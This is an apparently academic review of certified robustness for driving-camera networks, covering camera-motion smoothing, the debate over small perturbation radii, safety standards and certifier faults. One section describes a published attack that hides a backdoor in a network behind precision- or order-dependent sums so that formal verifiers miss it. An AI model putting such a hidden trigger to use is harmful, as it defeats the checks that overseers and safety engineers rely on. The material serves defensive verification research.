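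A check can finish without a proof even if no movement would fool the network, because the verifier also has to cover images that no movement produces. For any given angle, it lets each pixel take any value between its two lines. Durand and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01 when they calculated how far to move each line. If that refers to the 0-to-1 scale, it can leave each line up to 2.6 grey levels farther away than necessary. The network then has to withstand something close to an L-infinity perturbation of that size on top of the movement. More than half of the contest's sign images have a counterexample within 3 grey levels, so this allowance alone could prevent many of the proofs.

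The movements are also hard to relate to those of a car. The sign pictures are small crops, and Durand and colleagues chose a focal length for each dataset so that the angles would produce reasonable changes. On a real frame with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, turning the camera 5 degrees moves a sign by 175 pixels. A system that finds the sign and then crops it would follow the sign to its new position, so the classifier would see only a slight change of perspective.

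The published formulas for changes in camera position fit signs even less well, because they assume that the camera is looking at the ground. Under that assumption, a sideways movement slants the picture, whereas a sign facing the camera would slide sideways in it. The zeros in the last three rows are therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform on a real sign seen from a slightly different place.

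When the view turns, the method fills areas outside the original picture with black, and these black borders might also have caused failures. Durand and colleagues repeated the sign test with mirrored image content in these areas and got the same result.

They also trained a network to help pilots determine whether a runway is visible. It takes 32 by 32 pixel images and classified about 91% of its test images correctly. The method certified 16% of test images for position changes of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The training images included random rotations of up to 10 degrees, but training on random examples doesn't make a network easy to certify.

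The 16% probably doesn't measure how dangerous a 10-centimetre movement is. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and the runway is 500 metres away. In a picture 32 pixels wide, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the runway by about 0.006 pixels, which changes even an edge between black and white by only 1.4 grey levels. If the runway test used the same error allowance of 0.01, that allowance was larger than the effect of the movement.

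### Voting over camera positions

Randomized smoothing can work with movements too. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, add the random noise to the camera's pose instead of the pixels. Their method produces the view from many slightly different poses, runs the network on each and takes a vote. For movement along or around one axis, the certified radius is

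R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random movement, p_A is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. With σ = 10 centimetres, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 12.8 centimetres.

This works because movements along one axis add up. If the camera moves 5 centimetres forward and then by a random amount, the result is the same as one random movement that averages 5 centimetres. The noise is one number rather than six million, so the radius doesn't depend on the image's resolution, and the large pixel changes at edges don't matter.

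Hu and colleagues tested the method on MetaRoom, a simulated room with one of 20 everyday objects on a table. The test camera was 2.8 metres away, and the images measured 160 by 90 pixels. With 1,000 random poses per image and 99% confidence, a network trained on moved views reached the following certified accuracies:

| Movement | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 81.7% |
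| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8% |
| Vertical | ±5 cm | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 96.7% |

These ranges are large enough to matter. Moving the camera 10 centimetres towards the object from 2.8 metres away makes it look about 4% larger. A sign 20 metres away looks that much larger after the camera moves about 70 centimetres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in a twentieth of a second.

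The extra views are difficult to produce. Hu and colleagues used a *point cloud*, a list of coloured points in three dimensions, that covered the entire room at a spacing of 2.5 millimetres. A car would need a similar model of the street, including the pedestrians and vehicles there at that moment. The certificate applies to the vote over these views, so the car would have to produce them while driving.

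A robot arm can move its camera to view an object from several poses before classifying it, but a car can't stop to do this for a road sign. In a test with six objects, Hu and colleagues had an arm take pictures from ten random poses for each decision, then took a vote among the predictions. Voting raised how often the answer stayed right across ten test movements by between 0.1 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis. They didn't compute certificates in this test.

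### Covering a movement with small radii

Small L2 radii can still help certify a camera movement if they are computed for many images along its path. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide the movement into thousands of steps, produce the view at each step, and compute an ordinary smoothing certificate for it. If the certified balls around these views overlap enough, they contain every view in between.

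The views sampled along the camera's movement must be close enough together that no pixel changes more than once between two neighbouring views. Each pixel of any view in between then matches the same pixel in one of those two neighbours. The squared distances from the in-between view to the two neighbours add up to the squared distance between the neighbours, so the nearer neighbour is at most 1/√2 of that distance away. The movement is certified if all the sampled views get the same label and 1/√2 of the distance between each pair of neighbours is less than the smallest certified radius among the sampled views.

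For the single sign at 20 metres, a radius of 0.82 covers a shift of about a tenth of a pixel in each direction. Covering a 0.1-degree camera turn would take about 18 certified views, and many more for a street full of edges.

In MetaRoom, the method needed 3,500 views for a range of 10 millimetres forward and back, compared with 10,000 for smoothing over poses. This reduces the work of producing views but not of running the network, because each view still needs its own vote over noisy copies. Another version needs only the points visible from one camera position, which a depth camera can supply, but it uses 5,900 views.

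Certified accuracy was much lower than with smoothing over poses. At 10 millimetres, it was 22% without a denoising network and 39% with one. For a yaw of 0.25 degrees, it was about 15% without one. The paper's summary gives about 80%, but that is the 39% divided by the 49% achieved by smoothing over poses in the same test. That 49% is well below the 82% from 2022, even though the range was only a tenth as large. The accuracy was probably lower because the networks in the later test had trained on noisy images instead of moved views.

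The verification contest also has a MetaRoom benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues list among the tasks that the verifier nnenum attempted in 2025. Its camera movements are reportedly as small as 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees. This rotation moves the point at which a camera is aimed by less than half a millimetre at a distance of 100 metres. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it shifts the picture by 0.009 pixels, which changes an edge with a contrast of 100 grey levels by less than one grey level.

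The 2024 experiments used 3,400 views for a yaw of 0.25 degrees. If these cover both directions, neighbouring views are about 0.00015 degrees apart, so the contest's movement spans only a few of these steps. The contest's range is too small to include any movement that matters on the road, even though a range in degrees or metres sounds more relevant to driving than one in grey levels.

### When the car ahead turns

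A camera's view also changes when other road users move. *COMMIT*, by Huang, Chu and colleagues, certifies detectors against rotation of the car ahead and changes in its distance, while the camera stays still. Most of the detectors combine camera images with *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses.

The method uses median smoothing, with noise on both the image and the lidar points. Like pixel-wise smoothing, it divides the movement into small steps and certifies each one. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Huang and colleagues used 600 steps of 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 noisy samples each. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, but only if the views within each step differ from each other no more than the views at its two ends do. They tested this assumption experimentally but did not prove it.

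The tests used 62 scenes from the CARLA simulator, with images of 64 by 87 pixels. One certificate guarantees that the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and another that the detector's three-dimensional box overlaps the true one by at least half of their combined volume. The table gives the share of scenes with each certificate.

| Detector | Sensors | Detection, ±10° | Box, ±10° | Detection, ±30° | Box, ±30° |
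|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% | 100% | 50% | 53% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The camera-only detector never had a certified box, even at 10 degrees. A single image contains little direct information about distance, so small changes in the image can move the box a long way. Adding lidar helped CLOCs but not FocalsConv, so how a detector combines its sensors also matters. When the distance to the car ahead varied from 10 to 15 metres, CLOCs had a certified detection in 61% of scenes and a certified box in 48%.

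### Ranges and assumptions compared

| Method | Movement | Share certified | Guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homography, traffic signs | Up to 5° or 1 m | 0% | Deterministic | A flat surface for changes of position; a known focal length |
| Homography, runway | 10 cm | 16% | Deterministic | The same |
| Homography, runway | 1° | 1% | Deterministic | A known focal length |
| Smoothing over poses | ±10 cm forward and back | 82% | 99% confidence | A point cloud of the whole scene |
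| Smoothing over poses | ±7° roll | 88% | 99% confidence | The same |
| Pixel-wise smoothing with a denoiser | ±10 mm forward and back | 39% | Probabilistic | A point cloud of the whole scene or of one view |
| COMMIT, with the detector CLOCs | Car ahead turns by ±10° | 89% detection, 100% box | 95% confidence | A simulator, lidar and the assumption about small steps |

The percentages come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. The largest certified movements all come from simulated scenes, where a computer can produce the view from any position. Hu and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had tested their approach on real driving, because no suitable outdoor dataset existed.

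All these experiments vary one movement at a time, but a car that drives over a bump pitches, rises and moves forward at once. The theorem for smoothing over poses allows combinations, as long as any rotation stays around one fixed axis. The certified radius then limits the movements jointly. If the car moves 60% of the certified range in one direction, it can move up to 80% of the range in another, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

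The methods also assume that the camera captures each image in an instant. A camera turning at 10 degrees per second turns by 0.1 degrees during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears every vertical edge in the frame over about 3.5 pixels. The certificates cover only sharp views from different angles, so they don't cover this blur.

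## What is a certificate for a small radius good for?

A certificate for a small radius is useful for comparing versions of a network, finding defects in one, and ruling out errors from tiny digital changes to an image. It is a poor guide to how well a network performs in fog or low contrast. Training a network to withstand tiny changes often improves its performance on noisy and blurred images, but has made some networks worse in fog.

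### The case for small radii

Mangal and colleagues accept that the practical effect of a decade of research on small perturbations remains unclear, but they argue that the work is worthwhile. They call robustness within a small norm ball a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters. People usually can't see such small changes, so the changes shouldn't affect the network's answer. If one does, the network must be relying on something that has no meaning for the task.

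They compare this to a network that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, since tennis balls often appear next to dogs in photographs. They support this part of their argument with a thought experiment rather than measurements.

Their next argument is that a proof needs an exact perturbation set, and nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. A norm is a crude measure of similarity, but it is exactly defined. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a certificate for every harmless change. Driving needs less, because engineers can define a range of fog densities or camera angles exactly without defining similarity in general.

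Mangal and colleagues also describe norm-bounded robustness as the basis for other kinds of robustness. The work on brightness, fog and camera movement supports this, since it uses the same verifiers and smoothing theorem with different inputs. But it reuses the method rather than the certificates, so an engineer who wants a certificate for fog doesn't first have to certify a radius of one grey level.

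Some studies also link small-norm robustness to other benefits, including better results on unfamiliar data, easier retraining for new tasks and predictions that are easier for people to interpret. Only the first is directly relevant to weather, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### An end to attack and defence

The strongest argument for a small-radius certificate is that a better attack can't overturn a proof. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers had reported (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*).

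According to Mangal and colleagues, certification limits how much any method of attack within the certified radius can lower a network's accuracy. For example, if a network's certified accuracy is 60% at a radius of 2 grey levels, no attacker limited to 2 grey levels can push its accuracy on similar images below about 60%.

They also prove a guarantee for a system that checks each image as it arrives. It works like MRCert's guarantee for patches. If the attacker changed the image by at most ε and the received image has a certificate for radius ε, the attack hasn't changed the answer.

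This is compatible with the point from Cullen and colleagues that an attacked image can receive a certificate for a wrong answer, because the two results assume different attackers. If an image has a certificate for 1 grey level, an attacker who changed each value by at most 1 can't have altered the answer. But an attacker who changed values by 5 may have moved the image so far into the wrong class that the wrong answer is itself certified for 1 grey level.

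When the check fails, the guarantee does not apply. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can cause these failures on purpose to make the system less useful.

Both theorems assume a limit on the attacker, and the one about accuracy also assumes that images with different correct answers are at least 2ε apart. Mangal and colleagues report that this second assumption holds on standard datasets, but it can fail on a large camera frame when the important object is small. At a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a traffic light lens 30 centimetres wide and 300 metres away fills about 2 by 2 pixels. Suppose the light changes from red to green, lowering the red values of four pixels by 100 grey levels and raising the green values of four others by 100. The two frames are 1.11 apart in L2 norm. Balls of radius 0.82 around them overlap, so no network can be right about both frames and have a certificate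 of that radius for each.

If the images are far enough apart, there is a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. Mangal and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, but acknowledge that such a function may be hard to learn. Current training methods are still far from producing one. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares ways of training the same network design on TinyImageNet's small photographs. In the table, "adversarial training" means training on images that an attack program has altered, and "certified training" means training the network so that a verifier can prove its answers. The radius is 1 grey level.

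| Training | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under the attacks tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
| Certified (best method) | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

The certified network withstood fewer of the attacks than the adversarially trained one. The zero is an estimate, because the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on each of the first ten images. A proof for one grey level therefore meant giving up 12 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and it gave the owner certainty rather than better resistance to known attacks.

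### Attackers with easier options

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. The usual example is a stop sign altered subtly to fool a driverless car, but an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car needs a safe way to handle a missing sign anyway.

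As Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, the norm-bounded model also overstates the attacker's power in one respect. It lets the attacker change every value in the image, which requires complete control of the network's input, and someone using a sticker or paint doesn't have that control.

Robustness within a norm ball can also fail to protect against simple changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known network for handwritten digits that its designers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 77 grey levels. They could make the network fail on every image by altering only background pixels at least a short distance from the digit, which a person could still read. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, typically after six tries and without access to the network's weights.

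An even simpler attack is to change nothing and wait for an image that the network gets wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this attack succeed more often. On TinyImageNet, certified training raised the error rate on these images from 52% to 64%.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part of the argument. An attacker can repeat an error that is easy to find, and can often use it against many networks, so the ordinary error rate isn't all that matters. He proposed weighting the two kinds of accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present.

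If a defence lowers accuracy by c percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by g points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when attacks make up more than c/(c + g) of all images. For the certified network in the table, c is 12.0 and g is at most 28.5, so this share is at least about 30%. For the adversarially trained network, it is at least 3.4%. Few roads have attacks on even 3% of camera frames. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so a designer who fears one deliberate crash more than many ordinary mistakes could reasonably use the defence when attacks are rarer than this.

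Later position papers extend the criticism. In *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a benchmark with many types of attack, on which the best defence was right only 3.3% of the time against its worst attack. They expect new attacks to keep appearing, so they want defences that can also recover, by updating the network soon after someone discovers an attack. Such updates fit poorly with slow certification, because changing the network's weights voids its certificates and the verifier has to start again.

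Cullen and colleagues object to the argument that even partial protection is better than none. They say that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other protection, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. The first point is a prediction about behaviour, and they support it by comparison with privacy guarantees, not by a study of people who use certificates.

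The critics accept that small-norm perturbations can be useful in research. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally meant them as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped the solutions would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the solutions had not generalised, but Goodfellow still considered the work useful basic research.

### Does robustness to tiny changes carry over?

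If small-norm robustness were a minimal requirement for coping with real disturbances, networks that fail under perturbations of one grey level should also do badly in fog, blur and noise. Researchers usually test this with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain ordinary photographs altered by 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths.

The best evidence in favour comes from Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021). They trained the same network design in three ways and chose the radius that worked best for each. For the L-infinity network on CIFAR-10, that radius was 1 grey level.

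| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

On 32 by 32 pixel images, training against changes of one grey level raised accuracy under corruption by eight percentage points, even though the corruptions lie far outside that radius. On 224 by 224 pixel images, the gain was less than one point. The two datasets differ in more than image size, but the larger images are closer to what a car's camera records.

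Training at a larger radius, 8 grey levels, gave 73.8% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly below standard training. The network that withstands the largest perturbations therefore isn't the best choice for bad conditions. Adding random noise to half the training images raised accuracy to 85.0% without adversarial training, though noise is also one of the corruptions in the test.

The effect varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that adversarial training helped with noise and blur on CIFAR-10. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the standard network. It was also less accurate than the standard network in severe fog. Kireev and colleagues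 found that every method they compared with standard training was less accurate on fog and contrast, even at their carefully chosen radii.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, again mostly on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues attribute such results partly to published networks whose training radius hadn't been adjusted for this purpose. That may explain the lower average accuracy, but not the losses on fog, which remained after they adjusted the radius.

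These networks had no certificates, but in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10-C to test networks certified by randomized smoothing. They measured the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. It fell by up to 54% between clean images and those with the most severe fog, frost, snow, or changes in brightness or contrast. It fell much less under noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.

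To find out why, Sun and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the images. Patterns that varied slowly across the image reduced the average radius far more than fine ones. Smoothing probably encourages this weakness, because heavy noise hides fine detail but leaves broad areas of light and dark visible. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely on those areas, which fog changes. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by training on images with added patterns of many sizes, which suggests that a network needs training on the kind of change it will encounter.

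A larger certified radius on clean images doesn't guarantee better accuracy on corrupted ones. Sun and colleagues found that the SmoothAdv training method increased the average radius on clean images. According to *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), SmoothAdv did not improve average accuracy on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C over plain training with noise. The 2022 paper's own method did, so it is possible to improve both radius and accuracy. Mao and colleagues likewise conclude that certified training could help with unfamiliar images.

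*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found no simple relationship. It compared many networks' accuracy under attack at three radii with their scores on 106 other benchmarks of ordinary vision tasks and of similarity to human behaviour and brain activity. The correlations varied widely, and some changed considerably with the radius. On the behavioural benchmarks, networks that resisted larger perturbations often scored lower.

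Failure at one grey level therefore doesn't reliably predict failure under real disturbances. It suggests weakness to noise and, on small images, to blur. But the network that does worse at one grey level can do better in fog or low contrast, as also happened with some pairs of networks in the haze tests on speed limit signs.

The "minimal requirement" claim holds when the disturbance to be certified includes every small perturbation. A certificate for fog that allows for rounding to whole grey levels must cover a radius of half a grey level around every image on the path from clear to foggy. If the network fails within that radius of the clear image, the fog certificate fails too.

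### Comparing two versions of a network

To test whether a retrained sign classifier is more sensitive to small changes than the old version, engineers can run the same verifier on both, with the same images, radius and time limit. Despite their criticism, Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates may help to rank risks in this way.

A radius is useful for comparing versions of a network if each version passes on some images and fails on others, even if the radius doesn't match any real disturbance. The contest's sign networks had no certificates at any radius from 1 to 15 grey levels, so comparing them would require a radius below 1 grey level. L2 radii between 0.17 and 0.34 would suit the street-scene network that certified 88% of pixels at the lower radius and 34% at the higher. Using several radii is better than using one, because the ranking of the versions can change with the radius.

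The engineers should also compare the results image by image. Suppose the old version has certificates for 660 of 1,000 images and the new one for 640. If the new version lost 50 certificates and gained 30, the difference of 20 is 2.2 times its standard error of √80, so it is probably real. If it lost 220 and gained 200, the same difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

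Unequal tuning can also create a difference between methods. Mao and colleagues retrained older networks for handwritten digits with carefully chosen settings. At a radius of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a recent method's lead over a simple one in certified accuracy fell from the published 0.52 percentage points to 0.10 after equal tuning.

### Finding defects

An engineer can inspect the counterexamples that a complete verifier finds. If the smallest harmful change to a picture of a sign lies mostly in the sky behind it, the network is using the background, much like the network that relied on the tennis ball. The engineer can then crop the images more tightly or vary the backgrounds in training.

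For a network that reads stored 8-bit values, the search needs a radius of at least 1 grey level, since a smaller radius contains no other image. Verifiers usually search fractional values too, so the engineer should round the resulting image and run the network on it again. Very large radii are less useful, because a change of 50 grey levels may erase part of the symbol, and then a different answer isn't a defect.

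An ordinary attack program can find many of these images faster than the verifier can. The verifier is worth running mainly when attacks find none and the engineer needs to know whether any exist.

Some defects also show up without any search. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on photographs with heavy added noise. It classified 57% of them correctly when it received the noisy images directly, but only 10% of the published copies, which had been JPEG-compressed, although people could hardly see the difference. A search limited to one grey level could miss this defect, because compression often changes pixel values by more than that.

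### Small changes between the camera and the network

An attacker who has broken into the car's computers could change every pixel value in the digital image on its way from the camera to the network. But the changes need not be small, and a certificate that covered replacing the whole frame would need a radius of 255 grey levels, which no useful network can have. A cryptographic signature on each frame is a better defence, since it exposes a change of any size.

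A small radius helps only if something else limits the attacker. Suppose the car also receives a compressed copy of each frame over a separate, secure link, and rejects the frame if any pixel value differs from the copy by more than some tolerance. If compression can change values by up to 10 grey levels, the tolerance must be at least 10 to avoid rejecting unaltered frames. With a tolerance of 10, an altered frame can differ from the original by up to 20 grey levels, so the network needs an L-infinity radius of 20. That is far larger than the radius of 8 at which the contest's CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35%.

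Much smaller radii are enough to cover harmless processing. Software may hide a watermark in the lowest bit of each value, and two chips may round the same image differently. The table gives the radius that covers the worst case of each change on the 1920 by 1080 frame.

| Change to the input | L-infinity radius, in grey levels | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Storing values from 0 to 1 as 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.06 | 0.61 |
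| Rounding to whole grey levels | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Any change to the lowest bit, or two image decoders that differ by one level | 1 | 9.8 |
| Any change to the two lowest bits | 3 | 29 |

The certificates for street scenes cover the first row. Smoothing certified the right label for 82% of pixels at an L2 radius of 0.82, so for those pixels the loss of precision can't change the smoothed model's label. Covering the other rows would require L2 radii at least six times as large, or an L-infinity proof on a full frame, which no verifier has yet produced.

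If both chips are available, running the network on each with the same recorded frames is easier than computing a certificate, and it also tests everything else that differs between the chips. A certificate is more useful when the second chip doesn't exist yet, because it covers any pattern of rounding errors within the limit.

Chips can also differ in the arithmetic inside the network, for example by adding the same numbers in a different order. A radius around the input doesn't cover these differences, but the margin from a bound-propagation proof can. Suppose the verifier proves that the right class scores at least 0.3 higher than every other class for every image within the radius, and a chip's scores differ from the exact ones by at most 0.01 each. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.02, so the chip still picks the right class for all of those images.

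## What must be added before a certified radius supports a safety claim?

A certified radius can be one piece of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. By itself, the radius only tells engineers about a network's answers on certain test images. To conclude that a car is acceptably safe in some respect, they also have to show that:

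1. the perturbation set contains the disturbance that could cause the hazard
2. results on the test images extend to images met on the road
3. the proof holds for the software and chip in the car
4. the stable answers are also correct
5. correct answers on single frames lead to safe driving.

The main safety standards don't set a radius or a norm, so developers have to choose both and defend the choice.

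### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional-safety standard, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a network misreads a sign in fog. Deliberate attacks come under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

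ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed product requirements, so the document helps each project build its own safety argument. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers who work on the whole vehicle, which means a team certifying a network has to get its list of disturbances from them. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

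A late ISO draft includes an example argument with separate places to defend an assumption, an inference and evidence. A certificate is strong evidence, but most of the difficulties below concern assumptions and inferences. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also requires a safety case and sets no pass mark for performance.

The closest match to certified radii is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part covers formal methods. The developer first describes the *domain*, the set of possible inputs, by clearly defined attributes with limits. A *stability criterion* establishes whether the output stays the same throughout the whole domain, not just on a set of examples such as a validation dataset.

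A certificate meets this criterion only if the domain is the small ball around one image. The share of test images with certificates therefore summarizes many tiny domains, and ISO/IEC warns that such local guarantees don't extend to other samples.

ForMuLA, a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, applies formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. Each input has a physical meaning, so engineers can state a perturbation as a measurement error and require that signs of greater wear never lengthen the predicted life. It is much harder to state in advance what a camera network should do across its whole domain, because a single pixel value has no such meaning.

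### The disturbance in the hazard analysis

If the hazard analysis lists "the car misses a stop sign in fog with a visibility of 100 metres", engineers can record or render the sign in that fog, subtract the clear image, and check whether the difference lies in the perturbation set. In the earlier fog example, the sign's dark symbol changed by between 39 and 105 grey levels, so a radius of one grey level is too small to include that change.

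A radius of one grey level covers some disturbances, such as rounding errors and small differences between image decoders. These belong in a safety case if the hazard analysis includes them. For a self-driving car's cameras, ISO/IEC lists weather, pollution and lighting as the expected sources of variation, and a small norm ball contains none of these at strengths a driver would notice.

Starting from the hazard is safer than starting from the certificate. A team that already has a certificate for perturbations of up to one grey level may look for a disturbance that fits it, and the proof may then be valid but address a hazard that nobody was worried about.

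### From a hundred images to the road

Suppose a verifier certifies all 100 images in a random test sample. If it would certify a share p of all such images, the chance that all 100 pass is p¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.970, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the verifier would certify at least 97.0% of such images. Up to 3% may therefore lack a certificate. The usual two-sided 95% interval for the share runs from 96.4% to 100%.

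| Random images, all certified | True share with a certificate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74.1% |
| 100 | At least 97.0% |
| 1,000 | At least 99.70% |
| 3,000 | At least 99.90% |

One failure among the 100 images lowers the limit from 97.0% to 95.3%. An image without a certificate may still get a stable answer, so these figures don't estimate how often the network fails. Checking 3,000 images could take almost 17 days on one machine at the verification contest's time limit of 480 seconds per sign check.

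The calculation assumes that the images are a random sample from the *operational design domain* (the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to work). Test sets are rarely sampled this way. If the 100 images are ten frames each of ten signs, and all the frames of a sign pass or fail together, the effective sample size is ten and the limit drops to 74%. The limit for rain at night is also 74% if only ten of the images show it.

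Certificates from smoothing can also be false. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, there is up to a 9.5% chance that at least one of the 100 certificates is false.

A test sample can also become unrepresentative later, for example when a new sign design or a new camera is introduced. ISO therefore includes collecting field data and regularly re-evaluating the safety argument while the cars are in use.

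Another approach is for the car to certify each image as it arrives. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier that takes about 8 milliseconds per answer, fast enough for 30 frames a second. The validity of a certificate then doesn't depend on whether the road resembles the test set, but engineers still need a sample to estimate how often the check will fail.

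### The network in the car

Verifiers usually prove a property of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a car's chip rounds after every step. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the steps. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip splits long sums among many parallel units, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch.

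Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The result depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic, and it switches a hidden *backdoor* on or off. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

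One of these networks worked normally on a graphics chip when it received ten images at a time, but failed on the same chip with the same library when it received one at a time. Anyone who tested it only in batches of ten before running it on single camera frames would have missed the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues tried to find the backdoors with eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on which the 2026 contest winner builds.

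| What triggers the backdoor | Verifiers that found it | Test environments in which it switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Different precision (32-bit or 64-bit) | 0 of 8 | Every one with that precision |
| Order of a sum, easiest for verifiers | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of a sum, harder | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of a sum, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The four verifiers that found the harder backdoor did so partly by luck, because their looser bounds or their own order of addition included the bad result. All eight verifiers are proven sound for exact arithmetic. The experiment doesn't contradict those proofs, since the network lacks the bad behaviour when computed exactly.

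An ordinary network has no such neurons, and differences in rounding usually change its scores very little. A proof can still hold despite these differences if it leaves a clear margin between the best score and the next. The attack matters more when a carmaker buys a network from a supplier and can't inspect how it was trained. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, expect most software modules in a car to come from different companies, often as sealed units.

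The remedy is to hold the precision, rounding and order of operations constant in the car and to use the same ones for bound propagation. Szász and colleagues proved that this is sound for interval arithmetic when the order never varies. When the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the worst result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits, is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit.

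Many car chips also run a compressed version of the network, with weights rounded to 8 bits. Rounding the weights produces a different network, so the verifier has to check the compressed version. In its draft, ISO lists such optimisations among the things to consider for the computer that will run the network.

The safety claim must also account for the steps before the classifier. A sign classifier usually receives a crop that another network, the detector, has cut from the frame. Changing the frame by one grey level might move the edge of that crop by a pixel. Values along the sign's border could then change by a hundred grey levels, and the classifier's certificate wouldn't apply. Either the proof has to include the detector, or the engineers have to show separately that the crop does not move.

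### Faults in the certifier

A certifier is a program and can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in one that Leino and colleagues published in 2021, which uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how quickly the network's scores can change.

One fault concerned networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network gave the same answers. But the certifier calculated a much smaller Lipschitz constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which had been certified as robust, so the true robust accuracy can't be above about 13%.

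When all the scores were equal, a second fault made the program certify the answer at any radius, even though a tie is the least stable answer a classifier can give. The third was a rounding error that produced a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with tiny weights, so the program certified all their answers.

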